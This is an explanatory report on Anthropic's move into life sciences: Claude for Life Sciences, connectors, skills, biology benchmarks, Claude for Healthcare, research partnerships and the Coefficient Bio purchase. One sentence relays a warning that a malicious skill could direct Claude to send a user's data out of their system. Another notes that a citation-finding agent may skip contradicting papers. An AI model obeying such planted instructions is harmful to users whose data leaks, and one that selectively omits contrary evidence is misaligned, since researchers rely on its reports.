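# Anthropic's science strategy from Claude for Life Sciences to Claude Science, October 2025 to December 2026

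## Anthropic and laboratory research before October 2025

Anthropic is an artificial intelligence company in San Francisco that develops Claude, a family of large language models. These programs learn from huge amounts of text and can then write, answer questions, produce computer code and operate other software. In October 2025 the company began adapting Claude to the life sciences, which cover research on living things and the industries that depend on it, chiefly biotechnology and pharmaceuticals. Over the next fourteen months it launched a research application called Claude Science, bought a biotech start-up and began looking for drugs of its own. It wants to make life sciences research and development ten times faster, SynBioBeta reported in *Anthropic Is Hiring Biologists, Building Wet Labs, and Betting Big* (2026). How far software can achieve this depends on how much of the work of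 making a medicine is done on a computer.

Siblings Dario and Daniela Amodei run Anthropic, which was founded in 2021, according to Fortune (2026). The company is a public benefit corporation, so Delaware law requires it to balance its shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people its conduct affects and a public purpose in its charter. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) gives that purpose as building and maintaining advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. The wording does not mention science, though Anthropic has described faster scientific progress as a core part of its mission.

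Anthropic's revenue in 2025 came mainly from businesses and programmers. In September, Anthropic (2025) announced that it had raised $13 billion at a valuation of $183 billion, and that its run-rate revenue (recent sales projected over a full year) had grown from about $1 billion to more than $5 billion during the year. Business customers brought in about 80% of revenue, according to *Anthropic aims to nearly triple annualized revenue in 2026, sources say*, a Reuters story republished by ARY News. The best-known product was Claude Code, a programming tool. Within months of its full launch in May, Anthropic put the tool's run-rate revenue above $500 million, roughly a tenth of the total. Biologists could use Claude, but Anthropic sold no product made for them.

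### From target to approved drug

Most medicines work by acting on one molecule in the body, usually a protein, which drug developers call the target. To choose a target, researchers first read papers and search genetic data for signs that blocking or boosting a given protein would change the course of a disease. They then have to test the idea in a wet lab, where people do physical experiments on molecules or cells. For instance, they might switch off the gene for that protein and watch what happens to the cells.

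The next step is to find a molecule that acts on the target. Chemists can screen large collections of existing compounds or design new ones on a computer. Marc Tessier-Lavigne, chief executive of the drug company Xaira Therapeutics, told the SynBioBeta conference in May 2026 that AI had mostly helped to adjust existing molecules until 2023, when David Baker's laboratory showed that it could design entirely new proteins with high success rates. A computer design is still a prediction, so somebody has to make the molecule and measure whether it attaches to the target. If it does, developers call it a hit. A hit still needs a lot of work before it can become a drug, because it also has to be stable and possible to manufacture. Developers call an improved hit a lead, and the molecule they choose for development a candidate. Tessier-Lavigne did not expect to get a candidate at the push of a button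 "anytime soon".

The candidate then goes through preclinical research, which the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) describes in *The Drug Development Process* as laboratory and animal testing to answer basic questions about safety. To test the drug in people in the United States, the developer must then apply to the FDA for permission. According to PPD, a contract research company, the application includes animal toxicity data, manufacturing information and a plan for the human studies. The FDA has 30 days to review it, according to Biotility, a training programme at the University of Florida.

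Clinical trials usually run in three phases. The first is small and mainly tests safety and dose, the second is larger and tests for signs that the drug works, and the third is much larger and compares the drug with a placebo or an existing treatment. A trial can fail even when the target and the drug are sound, because developers may be unable to identify the patients who would respond. Tessier-Lavigne blamed two-thirds of clinical failures on this problem. After the trials, the FDA examines all the data and decides whether to approve the drug, and it continues to monitor for problems once the drug is on sale.

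| Stage | Work on a computer | Work in a wet lab, in animals or in people |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Choosing a target | Reading papers; analysing genetic and cell data | Experiments to confirm that the target matters in the disease |
| Design and discovery | Designing molecules; ranking which ones to make | Making molecules; measuring whether they bind; improving them |
| Preclinical research | Planning studies; analysing results; writing reports | Tests in cells and animals |
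| Clinical trials | Writing study plans; statistics | Treating volunteers and patients, then waiting for outcomes |
| Approval | Compiling the application; reviewing the data | Factory inspections |
| After approval | Analysing reports of side effects | Ordinary patients taking the drug |

Friends of Cancer Research, an American advocacy group, estimates that a drug takes an average of 8.5 years to go from early laboratory discovery to approval. Buntz (2025), in *Anthropic unveils Claude for Life Sciences*, gives 10 to 15 years as typical. Even with the shorter estimate, a tenfold speed-up would leave about ten months for the whole process, less than many late-stage trials take alone.

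Eric Kauderer-Abrams, who heads Anthropic's life sciences work, acknowledged when the first product came out that AI could not speed up clinical trials, as SiliconANGLE reported in *Anthropic takes aim at biotech with Claude for Life Sciences* (2025). He also told Tech Brew in *Anthropic’s new biology tools aim to expedite the R&D process* (2025) that even very successful design tools would leave some "90 steps" between a new molecule and the market. He hoped Claude could take over much of the analysis and regulatory paperwork in those steps. That would save substantial time, but it is hard to reconcile with a tenfold goal for the whole timeline unless trials also get shorter or Anthropic is counting successful drugs rather than years.

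### Connectors, skills and agents

Without outside tools, a language model answers from its training data, which does not include the latest papers. It can also produce convincing references to papers that do not exist. Anthropic addresses these problems with connectors, which let Claude query or act in outside databases and programs.

Suppose a scientist asks Claude whether people with two copies of the gene variant APOE4 suffer more brain swelling on lecanemab, an Alzheimer's drug. The connector in this case leads to PubMed, the US government's index of biomedical papers. Anthropic's *PubMed* page lists seven operations, or tools, that the connector makes available to Claude, and the question would pass through three of them roughly like this:

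1. Claude turns the plain question into a database query, something like "lecanemab AND APOE4 AND ARIA". ARIA is the abbreviation that trial reports use for a group of brain-scan abnormalities that includes this swelling, and a scientist from another field might not know to search for it.
2. Claude sends the query through the tool "search_articles". The connector passes it to the search service of the National Center for Biotechnology Information, which runs PubMed, as Scripps AI Enablement's *Anthropic PubMed Connector* entry explains. A list of matching articles comes back.
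3. Claude fetches the abstracts with "get_article_metadata" and, where the free archive PubMed Central holds the whole paper, the text with "get_full_text_article".
4. Claude writes an answer in plain language and attaches to each claim the paper it came from.

The scientist can now open the sources. A working link shows only that the paper exists, so someone still has to read it to check whether it supports the sentence that cites it.

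Most of Anthropic's scientific connectors use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that the company released in November 2024. Anthropic explained in *Introducing the Model Context Protocol* that developers had previously had to write custom code for every new data source. Under MCP, the owner of a database writes one small program, called a server, which presents the database's functions in a fixed format. Any AI application with a matching client can then use it. Connecting five AI applications to ten databases would once have required fifty links, but with MCP it requires only five clients and ten servers. This saves a lot of work in biology, which has many specialised databases.

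A connector gives Claude access to data, but no guidance on how a particular laboratory wants its work done. Anthropic introduced skills in October 2025 to provide that guidance. A skill is a folder of instructions, scripts and other resources that Claude loads to carry out a task in a set way. In the lecanemab example, a laboratory might use a skill to instruct Claude to look for randomised trials first and always report the number of patients.

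Anthropic's *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* describes how Claude loads skills. When a session starts, Claude receives only the name and a short description of each skill. If one seems relevant, Claude reads its main instruction file, and it opens further files only when the task requires them. This matters because a model can process only a limited amount of text at once. A skill can also contain code, which Claude can run without reading. Unlike a model's own reasoning, the code gives the same result every time. Anthropic warned that a malicious skill could direct Claude to send data out of the user's system, and advised users to inspect skills from less trusted sources, a precaution that is especially important for drug companies with unpublished results.

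An agent is a model that works through a task in many steps, using tools and checking results. In *Building effective agents* Anthropic contrasted agents with workflows, where a programmer fixes the order of the steps in advance. A workflow would run the lecanemab search once and summarise the results. An agent could narrow the query if it got four hundred papers, or try other terms if it got none. Anthropic wrote that agents cost more and that their errors can compound, as when a bad early search spoils the later steps that rely on it.

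In *Demo*, a tutorial from the La Manno Lab at the Swiss university EPFL, Claude reads the draft introduction to a paper, splits each claim that needs a citation into smaller searchable claims, looks for them in PubMed and picks two or three references for each. This is a convenient way to fill gaps in a draft, but an agent told to find support for a sentence may well pass over papers that contradict it.

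### What scientists had before the launch

Very little of this was in place for biologists before October 2025. MCP had existed for almost a year, but skills came out only the week before the first life sciences product, and the PubMed connector came out with that product. Anthropic wrote at the launch that scientists had until then typically used Claude for single tasks, like writing code for a statistical analysis or summarising papers. Drug companies also used it in other parts of their business, such as sales. Kauderer-Abrams said this use had encouraged Anthropic to build something specifically for researchers.

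Kauderer-Abrams told the SynBioBeta conference that the first Claude model to undergo extensive training in biology was Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026. Scientists who used Claude in 2025, including the first customers of Claude for Life Sciences, therefore relied on the biology it had learned in general training.

Anthropic's earliest organised effort for scientists was the AI for Science programme, announced on May 5, 2025. It offered researchers free credits for Anthropic's API, the interface through which other software sends requests to Claude. Anthropic said it would favour biology and the life sciences and choose applicants by their contributions to science, the potential impact of their project and the likelihood that AI would speed it up. It linked the programme to *Machines of Loving Grace*, a 2024 essay in which Dario Amodei argued that AI could greatly accelerate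 biology and medicine.

Reports differ on the size of the grants. Asim Ali of Auburn University told colleagues in a notice, *Anthropic AI for Science Funding Program* (2025), that they were worth up to $20,000 over six months. The University of British Columbia's *Anthropic’s AI for Science Program Opens for Applications* (2025) also gives $20,000. The Decoder's *Anthropic launches "AI for Science" grant program* gives $20,000 a month, six times as much, which is probably a mistake. It adds that applicants had to pass a biosecurity review and that Anthropic excluded applicants from countries including China, Russia and Iran.

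Recipients got the standard Claude models and no scientific tools. They needed someone who could write software against the API to use the credits, a requirement that suited computational groups better than typical bench laboratories. Anthropic later wrote that working with these laboratories helped it find new uses for Claude.

Within weeks the company advertised for a *Biology & Life Sciences Lead* to set its research strategy in the field, build a team and find partners among laboratories and research institutions. It asked for a doctorate in biology or a related subject, or equivalent experience, and at least seven years in the life sciences or biotechnology. Applications were due by June 13, 2025.

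The job went to Kauderer-Abrams, who has a doctorate in electrical engineering from Stanford. He had co-founded and run Detect, a diagnostics company, according to The Org's *Eric Kauderer-Abrams* profile. His experience was in building medical tests rather than developing drugs. He seems to have arrived in July or August 2025. SiliconANGLE wrote on October 20 that he had joined a couple of months before, and SynBioBeta wrote in early May 2026 that he had left his company ten months earlier to lead a team that "barely existed". Jonah Cool, a cell biologist and geneticist, came to lead partnerships.

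### Timeline to December 2026

- November 2024: Anthropic released MCP.
- May 5, 2025: It announced the AI for Science programme.
- July or August 2025: Kauderer-Abrams joined to lead biology and the life sciences.
- October 20, 2025: Anthropic launched Claude for Life Sciences, its first product for the field.
- January 2026: It followed with Claude for Healthcare.
- February 2, 2026: It announced partnerships with two American research organisations, the Allen Institute and the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, in interviews with Fortune (2026).
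- April 2026: It bought Coefficient Bio, a biotech start-up then eight months old.
- May 2026: SynBioBeta reported that Anthropic had opened wet labs for its own basic research.
- June 1, 2026: Anthropic confidentially sent US regulators a draft of the document it needed to sell shares to the public.
- June 2026: It launched Claude Science and said that it would develop drugs itself. Kauderer-Abrams, in remarks that AI Magazine printed, argued that Anthropic had to "live it" to build the right tools for the industry.
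- Around September 2026: The University of Rhode Island told its staff that eligible scientists could get a free year of Claude's team plan for themselves and up to 25 laboratory members.
- October 26, 2026: Anthropic filed its registration statement publicly.
- November 19, 2026: Anthropic went public and its shares began trading, as the Associated Press reported that month in *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever*. Articles from June that call the company "IPO-bound", meaning that it was heading for an initial public offering of shares, are therefore out of date.

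## The first products: Claude for Life Sciences and Claude for Healthcare

Anthropic launched Claude for Life Sciences on October 20, 2025. It combined Claude Sonnet 4.5, a general-purpose model released the month before, with connectors to scientific databases and programs, a first scientific skill, a library of ready-made prompts and help from Anthropic's specialists. Anthropic wanted a "meaningful percentage" of life science work to run on Claude.

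Companies also got higher usage limits for research, and consulting firms such as Deloitte and KPMG could help them install the package, Buntz reported. Individual researchers needed only a Pro or Max subscription, and small groups only a Team plan, according to Anthropic's *Getting Started with Claude for Life Sciences*. This made the package much easier to adopt than the AI for Science grants, whose recipients had to write their own software.

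### The six connectors

| Connector | What it leads to | What Claude can do with it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Benchling | Software in which laboratories keep their notebooks and experimental records | Answer questions about past experiments, with links to the original records |
| BioRender | A library of scientific drawings, icons and templates | Find material for a figure |
| PubMed | Biomedical papers and clinical studies | Search abstracts and read some full papers |
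| Scholar Gateway | Peer-reviewed papers from the publisher Wiley | Retrieve the passages that bear on a question |
| Synapse.org | A platform on which scientists share biomedical data | Find datasets, see how a project is organised and look up files the user may access |
| 10x Genomics | Analysis tools from a company whose instruments measure gene activity in single cells | Run analyses from instructions in plain language |

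Five of the six connectors mainly let Claude look things up, while the 10x Genomics connector was for running analyses. The Benchling connector is probably the most valuable to a drug company, because the company's Benchling notebooks hold failed experiments and small changes to methods that never reach a journal. The connector keeps the permissions already set in Benchling, so a scientist cannot use Claude to read a colleague's restricted project. Claude can also use Benchling records to draft study protocols and standard operating procedures. The Benchling and 10x Genomics connectors required Claude's desktop application.

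### The first skill: cleaning single-cell data

Anthropic's first scientific skill checks the quality of single-cell RNA sequencing data. Cells copy the genes they are using into RNA, so the RNA in a cell shows which genes are active. Usually, an instrument puts each cell in its own droplet and tags the cell's RNA with a barcode. The result is a table of RNA molecule counts, with a row for each barcode and a column for each gene.

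Some of the rows do not describe a healthy single cell. If they stay in, a cluster of dying cells can look like a new cell type. The skill follows the recommended practices of scverse, a community that maintains open-source software for this kind of data. A typical check goes like this:

1. The software calculates three numbers for each barcode: the total count of RNA molecules, the number of different genes, and the share of RNA that comes from mitochondria, the structures that supply a cell's energy.
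2. It removes barcodes with very few molecules and genes. Many of these are empty droplets that picked up stray RNA.
3. It removes barcodes with an unusually high mitochondrial share. When a cell's outer membrane tears, most of its RNA leaks out, but the mitochondria hold on to theirs.
4. It flags barcodes with unusually high counts, because two cells may have ended up in one droplet.
5. It drops genes that appear in hardly any cells.
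6. It plots the data before and after, so that the scientist can see what has gone.

Choosing the cut-offs is the hard part. Heart muscle cells are full of mitochondria, so a mitochondrial limit that works for blood would remove healthy heart cells. Analysts therefore often set limits relative to the sample, using the median absolute deviation (MAD), which is the median distance of the cells from their own median. If the median cell has 2,000 active genes and the MAD is 300, a limit of five MADs removes cells with fewer than 500 genes or more than 3,500.

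This was a sensible place to start because the steps are routine enough to script. A trained bioinformatician could already do the job quickly, so the main gain is for laboratory biologists who would otherwise wait for one. But the script cannot distinguish damaged cells from unusual ones. Neutrophils, a common white blood cell, contain little RNA and can fail the check even when healthy, so somebody who knows the tissue still has to look at the plots.

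### Protocol QA

Anthropic's main evidence that Claude had improved at biology was its score on a test called Protocol QA. Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.83, compared with 0.74 for its predecessor, Sonnet 4, and a human baseline of 0.79.

The test is part of LAB-Bench, a set of biology questions that the research organisation FutureHouse published in 2024. FutureHouse took published laboratory protocols, introduced an error into each and wrote a multiple-choice question about it. For example, a protocol for putting DNA into bacteria might give the wrong temperature for the heating step. The test-taker would read that no colonies grew and choose the change that would fix the problem.

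Sonnet 4.5 got about four more questions right in every hundred than the PhD-level scientists who set the human baseline. OpenAI's o1-preview had already beaten them in 2024, with a score of 81%.

Ho and Berg (2025) criticised the test in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, four months before Anthropic's launch. They were writing about bioweapons, but their points matter just as much to a drug company. The test's errors are artificial and may not resemble the ones people make, and anyone with the published protocol can look up the correct step. Ho and Berg also judged that models had largely saturated the test, meaning that scores were too close to the top to distinguish good models from better ones.

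The multiple-choice format also helps the model. When a real experiment fails, scientists don't have a short list of causes that includes the right one. OpenAI made its own version with open answers, on which experts scored 54% and GPT-5.3 Codex, an OpenAI model from early 2026, scored 43.8%. So a model can outscore scientists on multiple-choice questions and still trail them when it has to come up with the answer itself.

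Later tests are harder. *LABBench2* (Laurent, Bou and colleagues, 2026) replaced the old protocol questions with 125 new ones that use longer protocols and require a written answer. On the kinds of task that both versions cover, models scored 26 to 46 percentage points lower on the new one. The errors in the protocols are still deliberate, and each has to cause a clear failure.

*BenchBench-Protocol* (Sivakumar, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) avoids invented errors by using changes that scientists made to published protocols. The researchers work at Benchling, where scientists often copy a published protocol and adapt it to their own experiment. They compared the two versions and turned the differences into 149 tasks. Each task gives a model the published protocol and a scientist's question about changing it. A second model then grades the answer against a list of points that reviewers with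 PhDs had approved. The answer has to address both the change and the later steps it affects.

Claude Opus 5 scored 59.2% in August 2026, the highest of nine models, and the others scored between 34.1% and 47.1%. Benchling is an Anthropic partner, but an OpenAI model did the grading, so it is hard to attribute the lead to favouritism. Opus 5 missed about a quarter of the available credit even when the researchers took the best of its ten attempts at each task. Models did worse on questions that required an experienced scientist's sense of the most likely cause. The researchers chose difficult tasks, so the scores are probably lower than they would be on everyday adjustments. They did not test human experts or try the proposed changes in a laboratory, so the result does not show whether Claude's advice makes experiments work.

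### BixBench

Anthropic also wrote that Sonnet 4.5 had improved about as much on BixBench as on Protocol QA, but gave no figures. BixBench tests bioinformatics, the analysis of biological data by computer. FutureHouse and its collaborators built the benchmark from real studies. A model receives a folder of data and a question, such as how many genes differ in activity between two groups of patients. It must inspect the files, write and run code, and report a result.

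BixBench scores depend heavily on how answers are marked. In open-answer marking, another language model compares the answer with an expert's solution. In multiple-choice marking, a model matches the answer to one of several options, which may include "insufficient information". In *Rethinking the AI Scientist*, Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026) reported that their own system scored 48.8% on open answers and 64.4% on multiple choice. Anthropic claimed a gain on BixBench without giving a figure or a marking method, so customers can learn very little from the claim.

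Models have since improved quickly. In the first BixBench study, they scored about 17% to 21% on open answers, according to *Skill-Augmented Frontier Agents Nearly Saturate BixBench-Verified-50*. The 48.8% was the best reported score in January 2026. By September, *Bioinfoysis Technical Report* (Shao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) had reported 82.4% for a multi-agent system running on Kimi-K2.6, a Chinese model.

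Their work also supports Anthropic's decision to build skills. They ran the same system with OpenAI's GPT-5.4 on all 205 questions, and it answered 79% correctly with 78 skills loaded and 42% correctly with none. The skills made a far bigger difference than the choice of model, since the three models they tried scored within about five points of each other. These were not Anthropic's skills, and some of the gain may come from teaching the model the conventions that the answer key happens to use.

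Shao and colleagues audited the questions and found many with more than one defensible answer. One question is about the number of genetic variants, but the data table lists some variants several times, and it is unclear whether to count rows or distinct variants. In another case, a file of chromosome lengths labelled "Zebra Finch" was identical to the one for the jackdaw. On such questions, a model can do the analysis properly and still lose marks because its answer differs from the answer key.

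Domain experts had already produced a corrected set of 50 questions, BixBench-Verified-50. Claude Code with Opus 4.6 scored 65.3% on it, according to an updated version of *Speak to a Protein* (2025). In *Skill-Augmented Frontier Agents*, Opus 4.7 scored 84% and GPT-5.4 scored 88%, both with the same added scientific skills. The two studies used different set-ups, so the newer model may not account for all of Claude's gain.

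Most BixBench questions cover a small part of a research project. *BixBench3* (Koch, Wassie and colleagues, 2026) tested much longer work. It gave each model the raw data, aim and instructions on methods for 20 published studies. The model had to reproduce the studies' main tables and other data files, 138 in all. A file passed if it was close enough to the published one to preserve its biological meaning.

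In August the best model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, passed 48%. Claude Opus 4.8 was just behind with 46%, and the newer Opus 5 got 41%, partly because it put some files in the wrong format. An average attempt took 6.8 hours and cost $43. Scores fell to 10% on studies with more than 100 gigabytes of raw data. By mid-October, Google's Gemini 4 Argon led Edison Scientific's *BixBench3* (2026) leaderboard with 52.3%, followed by Claude Fable 5.1 with 51.5% and Claude Opus 5.5 with 50.2%.

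This is a big advance on the short tasks of 2025. A model that gets half of a study's files right in an afternoon is useful to someone who can tell which files are correct. However, the researchers had to prescribe the methods, because a valid alternative could have produced a different file and been marked wrong. The test therefore does not measure whether a model can choose a worthwhile question or decide how to study it.

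### Claude for Healthcare

On January 11, 2026, days after OpenAI's healthcare launch, Anthropic announced Claude for Healthcare. Kauderer-Abrams said in Fierce Healthcare's *Anthropic launches Claude for Healthcare to turbocharge AI efficiency at health systems* that the release was a set of connectors for existing models and products, "not new models or even new products".

The new connectors served the administrative side of American medicine. The first connected to the coverage database of the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, the public insurance programme mainly for people over 65. The database holds the national and regional rules on which treatments Medicare pays for. The second looked up ICD-10 codes, the standard codes for diagnoses and some hospital procedures. The third searched the National Provider Identifier (NPI) registry, which lists doctors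 and other providers, so that staff could check who had sent a claim.

Anthropic also offered what it called "HIPAA-ready" infrastructure, referring to the US law that governs how healthcare organisations handle identifiable patient information. Executives said customers could use Claude with such information for the first time. "HIPAA-ready" is not an official certification, and hospitals that use Claude still have to follow the law themselves. For most hospitals, the infrastructure was probably more important than the connectors, which are of little use if staff cannot put a patient's notes into the system.

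### A prior authorization review

Prior authorization is the process in which an American insurer decides, before a patient receives a treatment, whether to pay for it. The American Medical Association often blames it for burnout among doctors and delays in care, according to HIT Consultant's *Anthropic Debuts ‘Claude for Healthcare’ and Opus 4.5 to Engineer the Future* (2026). *How to use the Prior Auth Review sample skill with Claude* describes a sample skill that Anthropic published for the insurer's side of the process.

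Suppose a doctor requests an MRI scan for a patient with back pain that runs down one leg, and the insurer pays for such scans only after six weeks of physiotherapy have failed. A review with the skill would go roughly as follows:

1. Claude reads the request form and the doctor's notes.
2. It looks up the doctor in the NPI registry.
3. It checks the diagnosis code, here M54.16 for a compressed or irritated nerve root in the lower back, and the procedure code, 72148 for an MRI of that region without contrast dye.
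4. It searches the CMS database and the insurer's own documents for the rule that applies.
5. It extracts the relevant facts from the notes, such as the dates of the physiotherapy, and confirms that all the required documents are there.
6. It summarises the case for medical necessity and proposes an approval or a denial, citing its evidence.
7. A clinical reviewer at the insurer checks the work and decides.

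Steps 2 and 3 are simple lookups, and a mistake there is easy to catch. Step 5 is riskier. If the notes say that the doctor *recommended* six weeks of physiotherapy, Claude might record that the patient completed it, or it might miss a letter from the physiotherapist and propose a denial. The reviewer would find either mistake by opening the notes, but the skill saves time by letting the reviewer read less of them. How well it works therefore depends a lot on how carefully people check its proposals, especially the denials.

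Anthropic also offered Claude to help doctors and hospitals write stronger appeals against insurance denials and to help insurers process those appeals faster, TechTarget reported. If both sides adopt it, Claude may draft both the denial and the appeal. Denials and appeals would take less time to write, but there could well be more of them.

### Early results in healthcare

*Anthropic's Claude heads deeper into healthcare with HIPAA-ready tools* (Buntz, 2026) reported Anthropic's own test results for Claude Opus 4.5, the company's most capable model at the time. The model got 92.3% of medical calculations right and completed 61.3% of complex, multi-step medical tasks. Buntz pointed out that 92.3% accuracy means roughly one wrong answer in 13, while the validated calculators that hospitals use for drug doses make practically no errors. To him, the 61.3% completion rate suggested an assistant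 whose drafts need review.

The best-known customer result came from Banner Health, an American hospital system with more than 22,000 clinical providers on its Claude platform. It reported that 85% of users worked faster and with better accuracy. EMARKETER's *Anthropic debuts Claude for Healthcare as competition heats up* attributes the figure to Anthropic and says clinicians reported it themselves. People can usually tell whether a tool saves them time, though they tend to be worse at estimating how much. The result is decent evidence that staff liked Claude, but it is weak evidence that they made fewer mistakes, because people can't report errors they didn't notice.

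In a survey of 1,000 physicians published in December 2025, 3% said they used Claude and 45% said they used OpenEvidence, a medical search tool. Anthropic was selling mainly to organisations rather than to individual doctors, so the survey is better evidence of its starting point than of its prospects.

### Patient records and clinical trials

The January launch also let Americans with a Pro or Max subscription connect Claude to their medical records through HealthEx, a start-up that gathers records from more than 50,000 health systems. *Anthropic unveils Claude for Healthcare, expands life science features* (Kahn, 2026) reports that users turn on the connector, verify their identity and link their hospital and doctor accounts. HealthEx then combines the records. When a user asks what a cholesterol result means, Claude requests only the relevant categories, perhaps recent laboratory reports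 and medications, and can ask permission to look further back.

Anthropic said users could withdraw access at any time and that it would never train models on their health data. Requesting only a few categories limits how much private information passes through Claude, but Claude can then miss something important in the parts of the record it did not open.

For drug companies, Anthropic extended Claude for Life Sciences from early research into clinical trials. It added connectors to Medidata, whose software many companies use to run trials, and to ClinicalTrials.gov, the US government's public trial registry. It also added connectors to bioRxiv and medRxiv, which host papers before peer review; Open Targets, a database of possible drug targets; and ChEMBL, which records how chemical compounds act in biological tests.

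In a demonstration video, Claude drafted the protocol for a mid-stage trial of an imaginary Parkinson's drug. A protocol sets out who can take part, what they receive and how the researchers will measure the effect. Anthropic said the drafting took about an hour instead of many days. Buntz reported that Anthropic also said in its materials that a biostatistician, clinical experts, an ethics board and lawyers would all have to approve such a draft before anyone used it.

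## Research partners, the Coefficient Bio purchase and new people in 2026

Claude for Life Sciences and Claude for Healthcare were packages that customers could sign up for. During 2026 Anthropic also began building agents with research institutes, brought in people who had worked on drug development, and joined a project to collect DNA from around the world.

### The Allen Institute and the Howard Hughes Medical Institute

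On February 2, Anthropic (2026) named the Allen Institute and the Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI) as its founding partners in the life sciences. The Allen Institute is a nonprofit research organisation in Seattle that Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen set up in 2003. HHMI is a large private funder of biomedical research, and its work with Anthropic centres on Janelia, its research campus in Virginia.

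Both institutions make things that other scientists use. The Allen Institute publishes maps of the mouse brain that show where genes are active, and researchers at Janelia developed GCaMP, a protein that lights up when a neuron fires. Jonah Cool said this was why Anthropic wanted to work with them, in an interview for *Anthropic announces partnerships with Allen Institute and Howard Hughes Medical Institute* (Goldman, 2026). If an agent helps the Allen Institute finish a brain map sooner, everyone who uses the map benefits.

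Anthropic contributes its models and experience with agents, and the institutes contribute data, instruments and scientists who will use the agents in their daily work. Anthropic also hopes to learn from the failures, and it wrote that work with the Allen Institute reveals problems that more controlled settings miss. That is a good reason for the partnership, since even the hardest benchmarks have prescribed methods or planted errors, unlike the work of a real laboratory.

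The Allen Institute published its own account on February 10, describing four jobs for the agents. The last column of the table gives a possible way for a scientist to check each one.

| Job | What the agent would do | A possible check |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Metadata | Describe and categorise brain data, which would take people months | Compare a sample with the laboratory's own records |
| Data analysis | Look for patterns across petabytes (millions of gigabytes) of different kinds of data and suggest hypotheses | Look for the same pattern in data the agent has not seen |
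| DNA design | Design DNA that performs a chosen function in the body | Make the DNA and test it in cells |
| Annotation | Classify brain cells by function, shape and other properties | Have experts label some of the same cells |

Three of the four jobs use existing data. Only DNA design needs a wet lab to check the agent's work, so an agent will probably save the smallest share of the total time on that job.

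Anthropic plans to divide the analysis among several specialised agents. Suppose a team wants to know which brain cells die first in a disease. One agent could match each cell's gene activity with microscope images of the same tissue. Another could keep a knowledge graph, a network of linked facts such as which cell type makes which protein. A third could estimate the order in which the cells change, and a fourth could propose an experiment to test that order. If the first agent mislabels a group of cells, the mistake will probably affect the proposed experiment, so the early labels need the closest checking.

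The Allen Institute wrote of "custom, autonomous AI agents" that work independently, while Anthropic stressed that researchers would stay in control of the scientific direction. Both can be true if scientists choose the questions and agents do the sorting. But nobody can review petabytes of labels one by one, so in practice control would mean checking samples.

Andrew Hickl, the Allen Institute's chief technology officer, wants more capacity because he thinks scientists have plenty of good ideas but too little time to explore them. Grace Huynh, who directs the institute's AI applications, told Goldman that she wanted to use AI for particular steps, such as analyses that take months, rather than everywhere. Many of the institute's researchers were already using Anthropic's tools, especially Claude Code, before the partnership.

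HHMI's part focuses more on running experiments. Anthropic says the agents there will combine a laboratory's experimental knowledge and connect it to instruments and analysis software. The work is part of AI@HHMI, a programme that HHMI announced in 2024 and that already included projects on protein design and on how the brain produces thought. HHMI will also help develop Claude, so that its scientists' needs can shape later versions.

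Cool hoped that agents would eventually help choose experiments too. A scientist might have a hundred experiments in mind and money for ten, and Claude would help rank them. This could save more time than faster analysis, because a failed experiment can take months. Claude's rankings would also be much harder to check than its analysis. Scientists can discover a wrong cell label later, but they wouldn't learn that Claude had ranked a good experiment eleventh, because they wouldn't run it.

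Neither Anthropic nor the Allen Institute gave a budget, a deadline or a measure of success in its announcement. Both aimed to cut months of work to hours. The most visible sign of use since then is a report on the website Noqta, which names the Allen Institute's Jérôme Lecoq among the scientists who described working with Claude Science. Claude Science is a general product, however, so his experience is weak evidence about the custom agents that the institute set out to build.

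### The purchase of Coefficient Bio

Two months after these announcements, Anthropic bought Coefficient Bio, a New York start-up with almost no public profile. The Information broke the news on April 2, citing one person with knowledge of the deal. The next day, *Anthropic Buys Stealth Dimension-Backed Coefficient Bio in $400M+ Stock Deal* (Newcomer, 2026) put the price at just over $400 million, all in Anthropic stock. It cited a letter to investors from Dimension, the venture capital firm that owned half the start-up.

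Anthropic declined to comment. Sources close to the deal told TechCrunch that it had closed but would not discuss the amount, according to TechInformed's *Anthropic moves deeper into biotech with reported Coefficient Bio deal*. The purchase is therefore well supported, but the price depends on an unnamed source and a letter from a seller with good reason to advertise its success, though the two agree closely.

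Coefficient was about eight months old. The Information's source put its staff at fewer than ten, and Fierce Biotech's *Anthropic acquires stealth AI startup Coefficient Bio in $400M deal* gives six, from the business database PitchBook. The reports name four founders between them:

- Aris Theologis, the chief executive, had held senior posts at the life sciences companies Evozyne and Paragon Biosciences.
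- Nathan Frey, the chief technology officer, had led a group at Prescient Design, the computational drug discovery unit of the drug company Genentech. Fierce Biotech places him at Biogen, but his own website says Genentech.
- Samuel Stanton had been a machine learning scientist at Prescient Design.
- Joyce Hong had spent nearly five years at Roivant Sciences, a drug developer.

Frey and Stanton had published methods for designing proteins. Buntz (2026), in *Anthropic’s $400M acquisition of Coefficient Bio signals a deeper push*, reports that Frey won an award in 2024 at ICLR, a leading machine learning conference, for work on "walk-jump sampling". This method adds random noise to known protein sequences, takes many small steps through the noisy versions and then removes the noise in a single step to produce a new sequence. In 2023, Frey and Stanton co-wrote a paper on guided diffusion, which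 removes the noise gradually and steers each step towards a property the designer wants, such as tighter binding to a target.

It is less clear what they were building at Coefficient. The Information described a platform for AI to plan drug research, manage regulatory strategy and identify new drug opportunities. Newcomer described AI models for biological research and an ambition to reach "artificial superintelligence for science". Perhaps the company was doing both, building new models and planning software that ran on them. The planning software would suit Anthropic well, because Kauderer-Abrams had said that most of the steps in bringing a new molecule to market come after its design.

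The price was more than $40 million per employee, or about $67 million if there were six. The Next Web's *Anthropic just paid $400 million for a startup* notes that Coefficient had no publicly known product or disclosed revenue, and treats the price as a bet on what its researchers could build at Anthropic.

Dimension's letter supports this reading. The firm boasted of an internal rate of return of 38,513%, an annualized figure that is so high partly because Dimension held the investment so briefly. If Dimension put in all its money when Coefficient began, eight months at that rate would multiply it about 53 times. For a half share of the $400 million price, the original investment would have been about $4 million. If the money went in only four months before the sale, it would have been about $27 million. Either sum is a small fraction of the price and would not have paid for much laboratory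 work. Anthropic may also have acquired useful unpublished models, but a handful of people had only eight months to build them.

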